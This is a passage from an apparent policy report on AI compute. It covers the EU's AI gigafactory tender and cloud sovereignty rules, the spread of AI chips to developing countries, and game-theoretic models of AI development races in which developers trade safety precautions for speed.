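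Virkkunen called the delays "very regrettable" and said she hoped the projects could start within a year. The winners have up to 18 months to begin operations after signing their contracts. If they sign in November 2027, the last sites might not open until May 2029, more than four years after the announcement.

### What the public money pays for

The competition has two categories. The funding figures below come from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and the chip figures come from Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body.

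| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI chips at full size | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The companies have to pay for construction themselves. In return, the EU and the participating countries promise to buy computing time once a site is running. A guaranteed customer makes it easier for the owners to borrow. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that the countries must at least match the EU's purchases. If the countries match them exactly, public purchases can cover up to 34% of the equipment cost.

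That is 34% of the computing equipment only. Suppose a site costs €5 billion, in line with the Commission's estimate, and 80% of this goes to computing equipment:

€5 billion × 0.80 × 0.34 = €1.36 billion

This is 27% of the whole site, and most of it is uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion to the program so far. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments haven't agreed on. The Czech newspaper e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that planned total public support has fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion.

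Even at full size, the seven sites would be modest by American standards, with at least 600,000 chips between them. If each chip were as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would equal about 1.5 million H100e, some 30% more than SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had in August 2026. Chips bought in 2028 will be faster, but everyone else will be buying faster chips too.

### Doubts among the bidders

Several large groups still intend to bid. According to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, Telefónica leads one with the Spanish government and the bank Santander, and the French telecom companies Orange and Iliad belong to another. The Swedish operator Telia has joined Nokia, the British cloud company Nscale and two other firms to propose linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but has doubts about the economics.

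Other companies share those doubts. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report, based on three anonymous participants in the process, that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules reportedly require gigafactories to split their capacity equally between training and inference, while industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference. If the experts are right, much of the training capacity could stand idle. Three participants are thin evidence, but the tender itself seems to have been written with this problem in mind.

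Open Future points out that the EU's rules for AI gigafactories allow American hyperscalers and other global companies to become the main early customers, and that the services these companies sell from a gigafactory may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Bidders with such customers need a plan to attract more European ones over time, but a site could still succeed financially while mainly serving the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

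### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's other main measure, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, covers data centers of all kinds. Published on June 3, 2026, it aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years by simplifying permits and giving special support to strategic projects. Tripling in that time means growing 17 to 25% a year. If Europe's AI capacity grew no faster than that, its share of the world total would keep falling.

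The proposal also defines four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. digital-magazin's *Cloud*, which draws on reporting by netzpolitik, summarizes the first three and the share of government data that the Commission expects at each. The first level (70% of government data) requires only that data stay in European data centers. The second (20%) requires that no country outside the EU be able to switch the service off remotely. The third (9%) requires a provider based and controlled in the EU, with European staff. An American cloud company with a data center in Europe would therefore be acceptable for most government data.

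The act is not yet law. In November the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the proposal presented their amendments. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that they want the same standards in every EU country and warn of "sovereignty washing". According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also require private companies in critical sectors to assess which of their activities need a higher level of protection. Parliament has not adopted these amendments, and national governments have to agree to the final text.

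### Private and national projects

Most of the capacity Europe is likely to get soon will come from outside the gigafactory program. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that Europe will have around 2 GW by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries, and almost 21 GW by 2031. The forecast draws on a database of existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 MW, including those in Norway and the United Kingdom.

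France would then have 37% of the total, or nearly 8 GW, and Norway and Germany about 2 GW each. The largest planned sites are in France and Portugal, with at least 1 GW each. Six countries, including Britain, have a planned site of more than 500 MW. France has prepared sites where companies can start building quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that even its gigawatt-scale projects will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

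Some of these projects are still at an early stage, including Portugal's half of a planned joint bid with Spain. If the bid wins, the Portuguese government has guaranteed a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, enough for roughly 260 MW, or about a quarter of New Carlisle's power capacity. Nothing is operating yet, and the public-private group that would own the site is still being formed and has not announced a chip supplier. ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) gives a cost of about €4 billion for the Portuguese part. The government has authorized up to €200 million to buy computing time there and expects EuroHPC to match it in the first phase, so public purchases would cover about 10% of the cost.

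The gigafactories will probably use American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

In the Czech Republic, České Radiokomunikace wants to build a gigafactory near Prague. It has already started on the data center and plans to open it even if it loses the competition, e15 reports. The site can apparently be built without public money, though such funding could make it larger or more European.

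### Sovereignty at an American site in Finland

Google's planned data centers in Finland show how much control a country gains from hosting an American company. The sites will be on Finnish territory, but the operator is American and uses American-designed chips, either its own or Nvidia's.

Finland does gain some control. Its authorities decide on permits, and they can tax and inspect the buildings and apply Finnish and EU law to what happens inside. Finnish customers can keep their data in the country. A service run from such a site should meet the first of the Commission's four levels.

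It would fail the third, because Google is neither based nor controlled in the EU. It might also fail the second if the US government could order the company to cut off a customer. The CLOUD Act, an American law, requires US technology companies to hand over data to the authorities under certain conditions. A legal opinion from the University of Cologne, written for the German interior ministry, concludes that this includes data stored in the EU, according to digital-magazin.

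Finland can't be sure that Google will build, because President Trump has threatened to stop the project and Google has much more to lose in Washington than in Helsinki. A European operator would remove many of these risks. It would still need new American chips every few years, so the United States could slow the operator's growth but would find it much harder to shut down its existing machines.

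### What Europe wants the compute for

Europeans disagree about how much compute they need because they want it for different things. Europe 2031 calls for a share large enough to support frontier AI and give Europe bargaining power. It argues that foreign companies and governments "will think twice" about cutting off a continent that owns a meaningful part of the world's compute.

Others mainly want enough capacity for European users, under European control. The European AI Forum, which says it represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports the gigafactories for this reason. Its letter to EuroHPC and the Commission, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), describes the goal as making sure that businesses, researchers and startups don't depend solely on providers from outside the EU. This goal requires far less compute than competing at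 the frontier, but it depends heavily on who operates the sites.

A third group would rather specialize in applications. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's adviser on industrial AI, has argued for putting less effort into European frontier models and more into using AI in industry. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen moved in the same direction in September 2026, when she said that Europeans don't need to develop the frontier technology to draw "the greatest value from it". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In the 2026 speech, she also called for frontier development to slow down.

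The choice between these aims depends largely on whether Europe can count on access to foreign models. If it can, factories and hospitals need inference capacity and good data, and a European frontier model would be an expensive extra. If access could end suddenly, relying on foreign models is risky, even if it is cheaper. Von der Leyen seems to accept part of this concern. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also said Europe needs its own AI capabilities for national security and must increase its computing power, though she gave no figures.

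### How realistic the Europe 2031 forecast is

Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Growth would slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because the supply of EUV machines limits chip production. The forecast estimates that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity goes to AI chips, they could make enough chips from 2026 onward for 390 to 430 GW, so 370 GW is possible.

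The European figures are more doubtful. In the forecast, Europe's share of world capacity starts at roughly 5%, rises to 8% in 2028, and falls to slightly above 5% in 2031. But if world capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it reaches 66 GW by December, and Europe's expected 2 GW is 3% of that. If the world total then grows by half in each of the next two years, to about 149 GW, an 8% share would be 12 GW, six times what Europe is expected to have at the end of 2026. Since most European projects take two to three years or longer, companies would already have to be building much of that capacity.

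The forecast also assumes that most announced projects go ahead. If Europe completed only half of the planned 21 GW, and the chips went elsewhere, its share in 2031 would be just under 3%. Europe 2031 acknowledges this risk, but argues that projects missing from its database partly offset it. That may be true, but the gigafactory delays suggest that European projects tend to run late.

In its ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15% of world compute by 2031:

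0.15 × 370 GW ≈ 56 GW

This is about 35 GW more than the default forecast. At New Carlisle's cost of roughly $32 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $1.1 trillion. The gigafactory program is intended to raise about €30 billion in public and private money.

Only very large private investment could fill that gap, and Europe 2031 expects American AI companies to provide part of it. That weakens its argument about bargaining power, which depends on Europe owning the compute. Europe could host 15% of the world's capacity and still have little say over the part American companies own. European governments would have some power over those sites, as Finland does over Google's, but the US government would have power over the companies that own them.

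### Whether governments should pay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry. Their finding about the cost of delay supports this. The Prague site also suggests that some companies will build without help.

This criticism applies less to the gigafactory program, because governments receive computing time for their money. The real subsidy is small if they pay the market price and use what they buy, but large if they pay for capacity that nobody in Europe wants. Open Future worries that by ordering very large facilities in advance, the EU is steering European AI toward models that need them.

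The case for public purchases is stronger when the aim is European ownership. Data center operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because a contract with one of them brings a faster return. A European cloud company can't offer the same security, but a government contract could help it compete. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members of Parliament leading work on the Cloud and AI Development Act, says European companies are asking for customers rather than subsidies, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*.

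Faster permits and grid connections would probably add more capacity than the gigafactories, at much lower public cost. But they would mostly help the companies that are ready to build, many of which are American.

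## What reaches developing countries

Developing countries have a fair number of ordinary data centers but very few of the machines that AI needs. In June 2025, low- and middle-income countries other than China had 16% of the world's capacity in data centers that rent space to several customers, according to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress. That is close to their 19% share of the world economy but far below their 65% share of the world's population. They had only 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Neither measure counts AI chips directly, but together they suggest that these countries lack expensive, specialized hardware.

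### The census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first map of where customers can rent AI chips. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer menus of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every cloud region and the Nvidia chips it offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, had AI chips.

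They then grouped countries by the best chip on offer. The A100 and H100 are suited to training. The V100, from 2017, is usually too slow to train a large model but can still run one.

| | Best chips for rent | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, India, Japan |
| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Nigeria, Qatar, UAE |

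Like the 2025 census, the map doesn't show capacity. It also leaves out Google's own chips and any cluster that a company keeps for itself. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, yet it was in the Compute South because its only cloud region offered nothing better than V100s. A country's category can change quickly. The UAE was in the Compute Desert, and three years later it is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States.

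Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts about why the best chips were in so few countries. New chips may reach American data centers first and spread later, in which case the gap between countries should shrink. But few customers train large models, and those who do can usually send the work to the United States without losing much speed, so cloud companies have little reason to put training chips everywhere and the gap could last.

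Later counts fit both explanations. By 2025, 24 countries had chips suited to training, although the newer census covered nine companies instead of six. Over the same period, the US share of new AI compute rose, so most of the new capacity still went where there was already plenty. The number of South American countries with AI chips may even have fallen. Argentina, Chile and Peru all had them in the 2023 count, but ITPro reports that only Brazil did in the newer one. Either the cloud companies had retired the old chips there or the researchers had stopped counting them.

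The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has since automated the count by collecting data directly from cloud companies' systems. Its *AI compute* page adds a middle category for chips that can fine-tune a finished model, or adapt it with a smaller amount of extra training. This category includes the V100, so by that standard the Compute South countries could already adapt models to their own languages in 2023. The OECD still can't tell how many chips a site has, and its count doesn't yet cover Huawei.

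### Why companies build so little there

An idle AI chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, so most of the obstacles in poorer countries raise the cost of an hour of use. Cassava Technologies, which is building AI data centers in several African countries, needs up to $720 million, or $60,000 a chip, for 12,000 chips and the equipment around them, according to The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries*.

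Suppose a company borrows this money at 6%, repays it over four years and has customers for 70% of the hours, as in the Carnegie model. It has to earn about $17,300 a year from each chip:

$17,300 ÷ 6,132 hours ≈ $2.82 an hour

Cassava's plans imply that each chip draws about 2.5 kilowatts. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 18 cents to the hourly cost of each chip. In the table, only one condition changes at a time.

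| Condition | Cost per hour of use |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $3.00 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $3.17 |
| Power fails 10% of the time, with no backup | $3.31 |
| Interest rate is 15% | $3.60 |
| Customers use 35% of the hours | $5.82 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that unreliable power can cost more than expensive power. The World Bank describes electricity in many developing countries as unreliable or prohibitively expensive. It cites a 2020 International Energy Agency finding that more than 60% of these countries face significant energy security problems. A company can buy generators, but they add to its equipment costs and need fuel.

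Capital is expensive because investors worry about political instability and unpredictable regulation, and local lenders often can't finance projects of this size.

Scarce local demand is the worst problem in the table, because the few customers have to pay for all the hours a data center sits idle. The World Bank estimates that lower-middle-income countries bought only 2% of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries almost none. Trade statistics miss a lot of cloud use, but a data center in one of these countries would clearly start with a small market.

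Licensing is a serious obstacle in fewer places, such as Malaysia and Brazil, where local companies now need a US license to import advanced chips.

Cheaper chips wouldn't solve the shortage of skills. Cloud companies often give free computing credits to startups and researchers in developing countries, but the World Bank reports that many credits go unused because too few people know how to set up and manage the work. Engineers who do learn these skills often leave for richer countries.

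### Who owns and uses the chips

India has the large domestic market that most developing countries lack. By early 2025, Amazon had promised to invest $12.7 billion there through 2030 and Microsoft $3 billion over two years. At New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, that money would pay for just under 500 MW of AI data centers, but it is meant for cloud services in general. The American companies own the chips in their data centers, and Indian businesses are probably the main customers. Indian courts have authority over the sites, but India has given up much of the tax revenue by granting foreign operators a tax holiday.

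Brazil wants the state to run part of its capacity. Its AI plan for 2024 to 2028, worth about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion), includes a cloud that two state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, will operate. Unlike Amazon, the two companies will need a license for any advanced American chips.

Malaysia grew much faster by serving foreign customers. In the 2023 census it had one region with AI chips, all of them V100s. By January 2026 a single site in Johor had about 280,000 H100e. Cloud companies own most of this kind of capacity, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance rent a lot of it. Malaysia gets construction work, electricity sales and some tax revenue, and its authorities can inspect the sites, but foreign customers own the models they train there.

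A host with mostly foreign customers can also lose them because of another government's decision. After Washington's November rule, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Malaysian data centers with similar contracts may have to find other customers or apply for a license.

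Cassava comes closer to African ownership. The Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa founded the company, and it owns its chips, although Nvidia is now a shareholder, according to TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour*. Bannier reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that Cassava's Cape Town site had more than 2,000 chips in November 2026. Cassava next plans 12,000 chips in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco, and hopes for 40,000 by 2030. If each were as fast as Nvidia's B200, the 40,000 would equal about 100,000 H100e, just over a third of the Johor site's computing power.

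Cassava has installed about 5% of its 2030 goal. A second South African site, in Johannesburg, has space for 20 MW but no construction date. Cassava says it found customers for its Cape Town chips sooner than it expected. This is the best evidence that African demand is larger than investors assume, but it is the company's own claim, and finding enough customers across a region for 2,000 chips is much easier than for 40,000.

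Cassava Technologies' users include African businesses and researchers. Its *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* (2026) announces that customers can use Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on Cassava's own chips. Customers who choose these models can keep their data in Africa. Cassava also resells models from Anthropic and Google, which probably run on servers abroad.

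Public projects in Africa are much smaller. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million to the University of Cape Town for a shared facility. The whole grant would buy about 100 advanced chips at $40,000 each, with nothing left for storage or networks. The university hopes to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by the third year.

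None of these projects is likely to employ many people. Cassava is also involved in a data center in Egypt that could eventually cost $1 billion, and The Herald Ghana reports that it should create about 200 direct jobs and 2,000 indirect ones. Even if the first phase, which would cost about $200 million, created all 200 direct jobs, each would take about $1 million of investment.

### What American and Chinese suppliers offer

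American suppliers have a large lead abroad. In the 2025 census, American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI-equipped cloud regions and Chinese companies ran 39, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Since 26 of the regions were in the United States and 22 were in China, American companies ran at least 61 abroad and Chinese companies at least 17.

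The US Commerce Department wants to extend this lead through its American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies put together complete AI systems, and American officials promote them to governments and businesses abroad. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each system has to include hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, and American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. Companies based in China or under Chinese control can't take part. Each group has to name a target market and the foreign competitors it faces there.

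In November 2026 the department selected 33 groups from 78 applications. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that selection brings government support but no export contract. The support can include help with federal financing and faster review of export licenses. That could make projects in poorer countries cheaper and quicker, but it wouldn't provide the customers or engineers those projects need.

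The program may also miss the countries that need it most. According to Mondaq, applications are stronger if American involvement could persuade the buyer to choose American technology over Chinese. Brazil or Malaysia can use that competition to get better terms, but a poor country has no such leverage if neither side is competing for its business. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Those deals will mostly be in richer markets.

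A second route, which the department planned to open on November 30, lets companies form a group for a single deal and supply only what the buyer wants. This may suit developing countries better than a complete package, since many need only a cloud service or a few hundred chips.

China has more to offer in cloud services and models than in AI chips. The World Bank estimates that China's share of world cloud exports rose from 1% in 2016 to 6% in 2021, and Chinese providers have done especially well in East Asia and the Pacific. Huawei sells cloud services abroad, but it has few AI chips to spare while Chinese companies are short of computing power. The American warning against using its Ascend chips anywhere may also discourage buyers.

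Chinese open-weight models can spread without any of this hardware, and a country can download one without a contract with a Chinese supplier. Most governments haven't yet chosen them, however. CNAS found 25 government-backed model projects that disclosed which existing model they built on, and 14 of them used Llama, from the American company Meta. Alibaba's models came fourth, after those of Meta, Mistral (a French company) and Google.

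A country accepts some foreign authority whichever supplier it chooses. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may apply abroad, as the American CLOUD Act does.

### Whether poorer countries need their own data centers

The economic case for renting is strong. Nairobi is about 5,900 km from Marseille, within the 7,900 km that Qu and colleagues allow for most AI work, so Kenyan users don't need a Kenyan data center for most purposes. A country that rents pays only for the hours it uses and doesn't own chips that lose their value within a few years. The World Bank warns that domestic sites can become "costly, underused infrastructure" and recommends that countries without basic digital infrastructure build broadband first. Africa has a growing number of undersea cables, but much of their capacity goes unused because too few lines carry the data inland.

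Separate national clouds would also give up the savings from sharing large sites. Bill Whyman argues this in an essay on The Republic of Agora (2025), warning that isolated "splinter clouds" would bring huge economic costs. Open-weight models make renting safer because a country can move the same model to another provider if the first raises prices or withdraws.

The case for domestic data centers depends more on political power than on price, because a government can enforce its laws most easily on its own territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a country with training chips could require developers to pass an audit before they train a model there. Compute South countries can at least decide which systems may run on local chips. The poorer countries in the Compute Desert have little such influence, and they depend on foreign governments not to cut them off.

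There is also an economic argument for local data centers. They can help universities and startups, but their owners earn nothing from most of those benefits, so private companies may build less than the country needs. The poorest countries have also gained little from the market for foreign computing power so far, as their tiny share of American cloud exports shows. Supporters of renting have to explain how those countries would pay for it.

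The argument about control is weaker when a foreign company runs the site. Suppliers now sell "sovereign" clouds and AI data centers to governments, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that this lets the companies decide what "sovereign" means. According to a Stanford study quoted in CIO Dive, such products may give a country more control over some parts of its AI, but the buyer will "remain structurally dependent" on the seller.

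The two sides disagree mainly about how busy a local site would be and how likely a foreign supplier is to cut off access. Renting seems clearly better for training large models in most poorer countries, because they have few developers who would use the chips. The case for renting is weaker when running models for hospitals, courts or tax offices, because demand is steadier and losing access would do more harm.

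Some protection against a cutoff is fairly cheap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB if each parameter is an 8-bit number. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, just enough to hold it. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $320,000. Serving a whole country would take many such servers, but a government could keep essential services running with a modest number. Those servers would keep working even if Washington refused to license any more.

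The strongest argument for domestic computing therefore supports a small site with a local operator and downloaded models, while the country rents whatever else it needs. A large site makes sense once customers have committed to using it. Small countries could share one, and Australia has considered letting Pacific island states keep data in its data centers under their own control. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* also cautions against measuring success by the number of local AI regions, since a country may reasonably decide to get its computing power abroad.

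## Models of an AI race and the effect of a small lead

As AI infrastructure spreads, more companies and governments can train advanced models, and the leader's advantage over its rivals may shrink. Researchers have used game theory to study how these changes affect the risks developers take. In the best-known model, a developer with a small lead takes much greater risks than one with a large lead, because it can't slow down without losing. Some later models support this, while in others the greatest danger comes from a developer that has fallen behind.

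### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which can stand for its talent, money and chips, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

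A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes only if:

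s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the winning team's safety level.

If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can set its safety level as high as 0.5. The follower then gets 0.1 whether it wins with a safety level of 0.1 or lets the leader win (0.2 × 0.5). With a lead of 0.1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.125, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%.

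| Lead (Δ) | Safety at e = 0.2 | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A lead of 0.1 equals the speed a team gains by giving up a tenth of the full range of precautions. Nobody knows how many chips or months that is, so the numbers above aren't forecasts.

### What happens when leads shrink

If a follower gets more computing power and the leader doesn't, Δ falls and the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This doesn't seem to have happened between countries yet, since the American share of new AI compute has been rising. It could still happen between American companies, which the model also covers.

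The three kinds of restraint have different effects in this model. A host country that blocks data centers its own leading developer needs may reduce that developer's lead. If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the developer becomes less careful, even though the country meant to slow AI development. A supplier country can widen the lead by refusing to sell chips to the follower, but may also make the follower more hostile. If the lead (Δ) rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while hostility (e) rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

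A developer can raise its own safety to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without losing. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what happens if it is required to go further, but the answer follows from their rules. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1, enmity is 0.8, and a law commits the leader to complete safety. The follower then wins by setting its safety just below 0.9, so the risk of disaster is about 10% instead of 87.5%. The leader is also better off, because the rival's win is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to it, while its own win without the law was worth 0.125.

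This works only if there is a single follower. If there are two followers 0.1 apart, they race each other once the leader drops out, and the winner's safety is back at 0.125. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on 0.9, the leader could win by cutting its own safety very slightly, and the two would start undercutting each other again.

### More teams and less secrecy

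Adding teams usually shrinks the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the average gap between the top two teams is μ ÷ (n + 1). For μ = 1, the average gap is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

They also vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 0.8. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At μ = 10, capability matters ten times as much.

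| Risk of disaster | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 63% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| All teams know all capabilities | 59% | 79% | 8% | 18% |

More teams mean more risk in most of these cases. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

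In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know their positions, because they can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting precautions would change it.

This result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Trager (2024) points out that a country that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Openness is therefore usually safer than each side knowing only its own capability, unless a small lead is enough to decide the race.

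The result about numbers has more support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. If the same supply of chips were spread among more developers, the industry could therefore become less careful.

Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to derive the payoff a team can expect before anyone knows who is ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and μ = 1, that payoff is about 0.25 if capabilities become public and the teams race, compared with 0.6 if both choose complete safety.

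### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

People often describe a situation as a prisoner's dilemma when everyone would gain from restraint but nobody chooses it. The table below uses made-up payoffs, with country A's payoff first in each cell and country B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country A does better by racing whether or not B races. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each.

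*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, is a different game. It calls this game a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game. These are the paper's payoffs, with A's first (its own table seems to list B's first).

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
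| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a country racing alone gets 2 instead of 12. Each country now prefers restraint if the other restrains, and races only if it expects the other to race.

They base the low payoff for winning alone on a belief held by supporters of racing, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a strong motive to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow that country's democracy.

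How much trust restraint requires depends on the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition. If p is the probability that the other side restrains, then restraint is better when:

p × (payoff if both restrain) + (1 − p) × (payoff from restraining alone) > p × (payoff from racing alone) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both race)

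With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country does better by holding back if 10p > 2p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that the other country also holds back. This is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, which supports their view that imperfect verification could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing however likely the other is to hold back.

Another example in their paper describes the same kind of game, but restraint would be very hard rather than fairly easy, because it requires much more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one anyway, it should go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China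 would too.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes the country less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster, so it assumes from the start that racing is the better choice. The paper justifies this on the grounds that governments fear defeat now more than a loss of control later. That may be true of many governments, but it doesn't show that they are right to fear defeat more.

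*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models both the prize for winning and the danger of racing. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins. The parameter σ sets how much chance affects who wins. The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas for the odds, with a disaster valued at zero and the other country assumed to pause.

If two countries are level and chance matters little (σ = 0.1), a country that races while the other does not raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Racing is then better than pausing if losing would mean giving up more than 39% of the value of winning. If chance matters a lot (σ = 0.5), racing raises the country's chance of winning only to 57%, and pausing is better even if the loser gets nothing.

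If one country has a lead of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the leader prefers to pause as long as its rival pauses too, however bad losing would be. But the follower is more tempted to race than when the two were level, and it races if the harm from losing exceeds 22% of the value of winning.

### When the country behind is more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues leave out this temptation because their follower has no chance of winning unless it outscores the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a chance even when it doesn't. In its model, two countries gradually learn how to build a dangerous technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries.

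The most powerful AI the follower can build is one it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with less risk. When enmity is high and the crude version has a reasonable chance of success, the follower deploys it rather than waiting, so the world is safer if the follower catches up. When enmity is moderate or the crude version would probably fail, the follower waits, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap. The same pattern appears with three or more countries.

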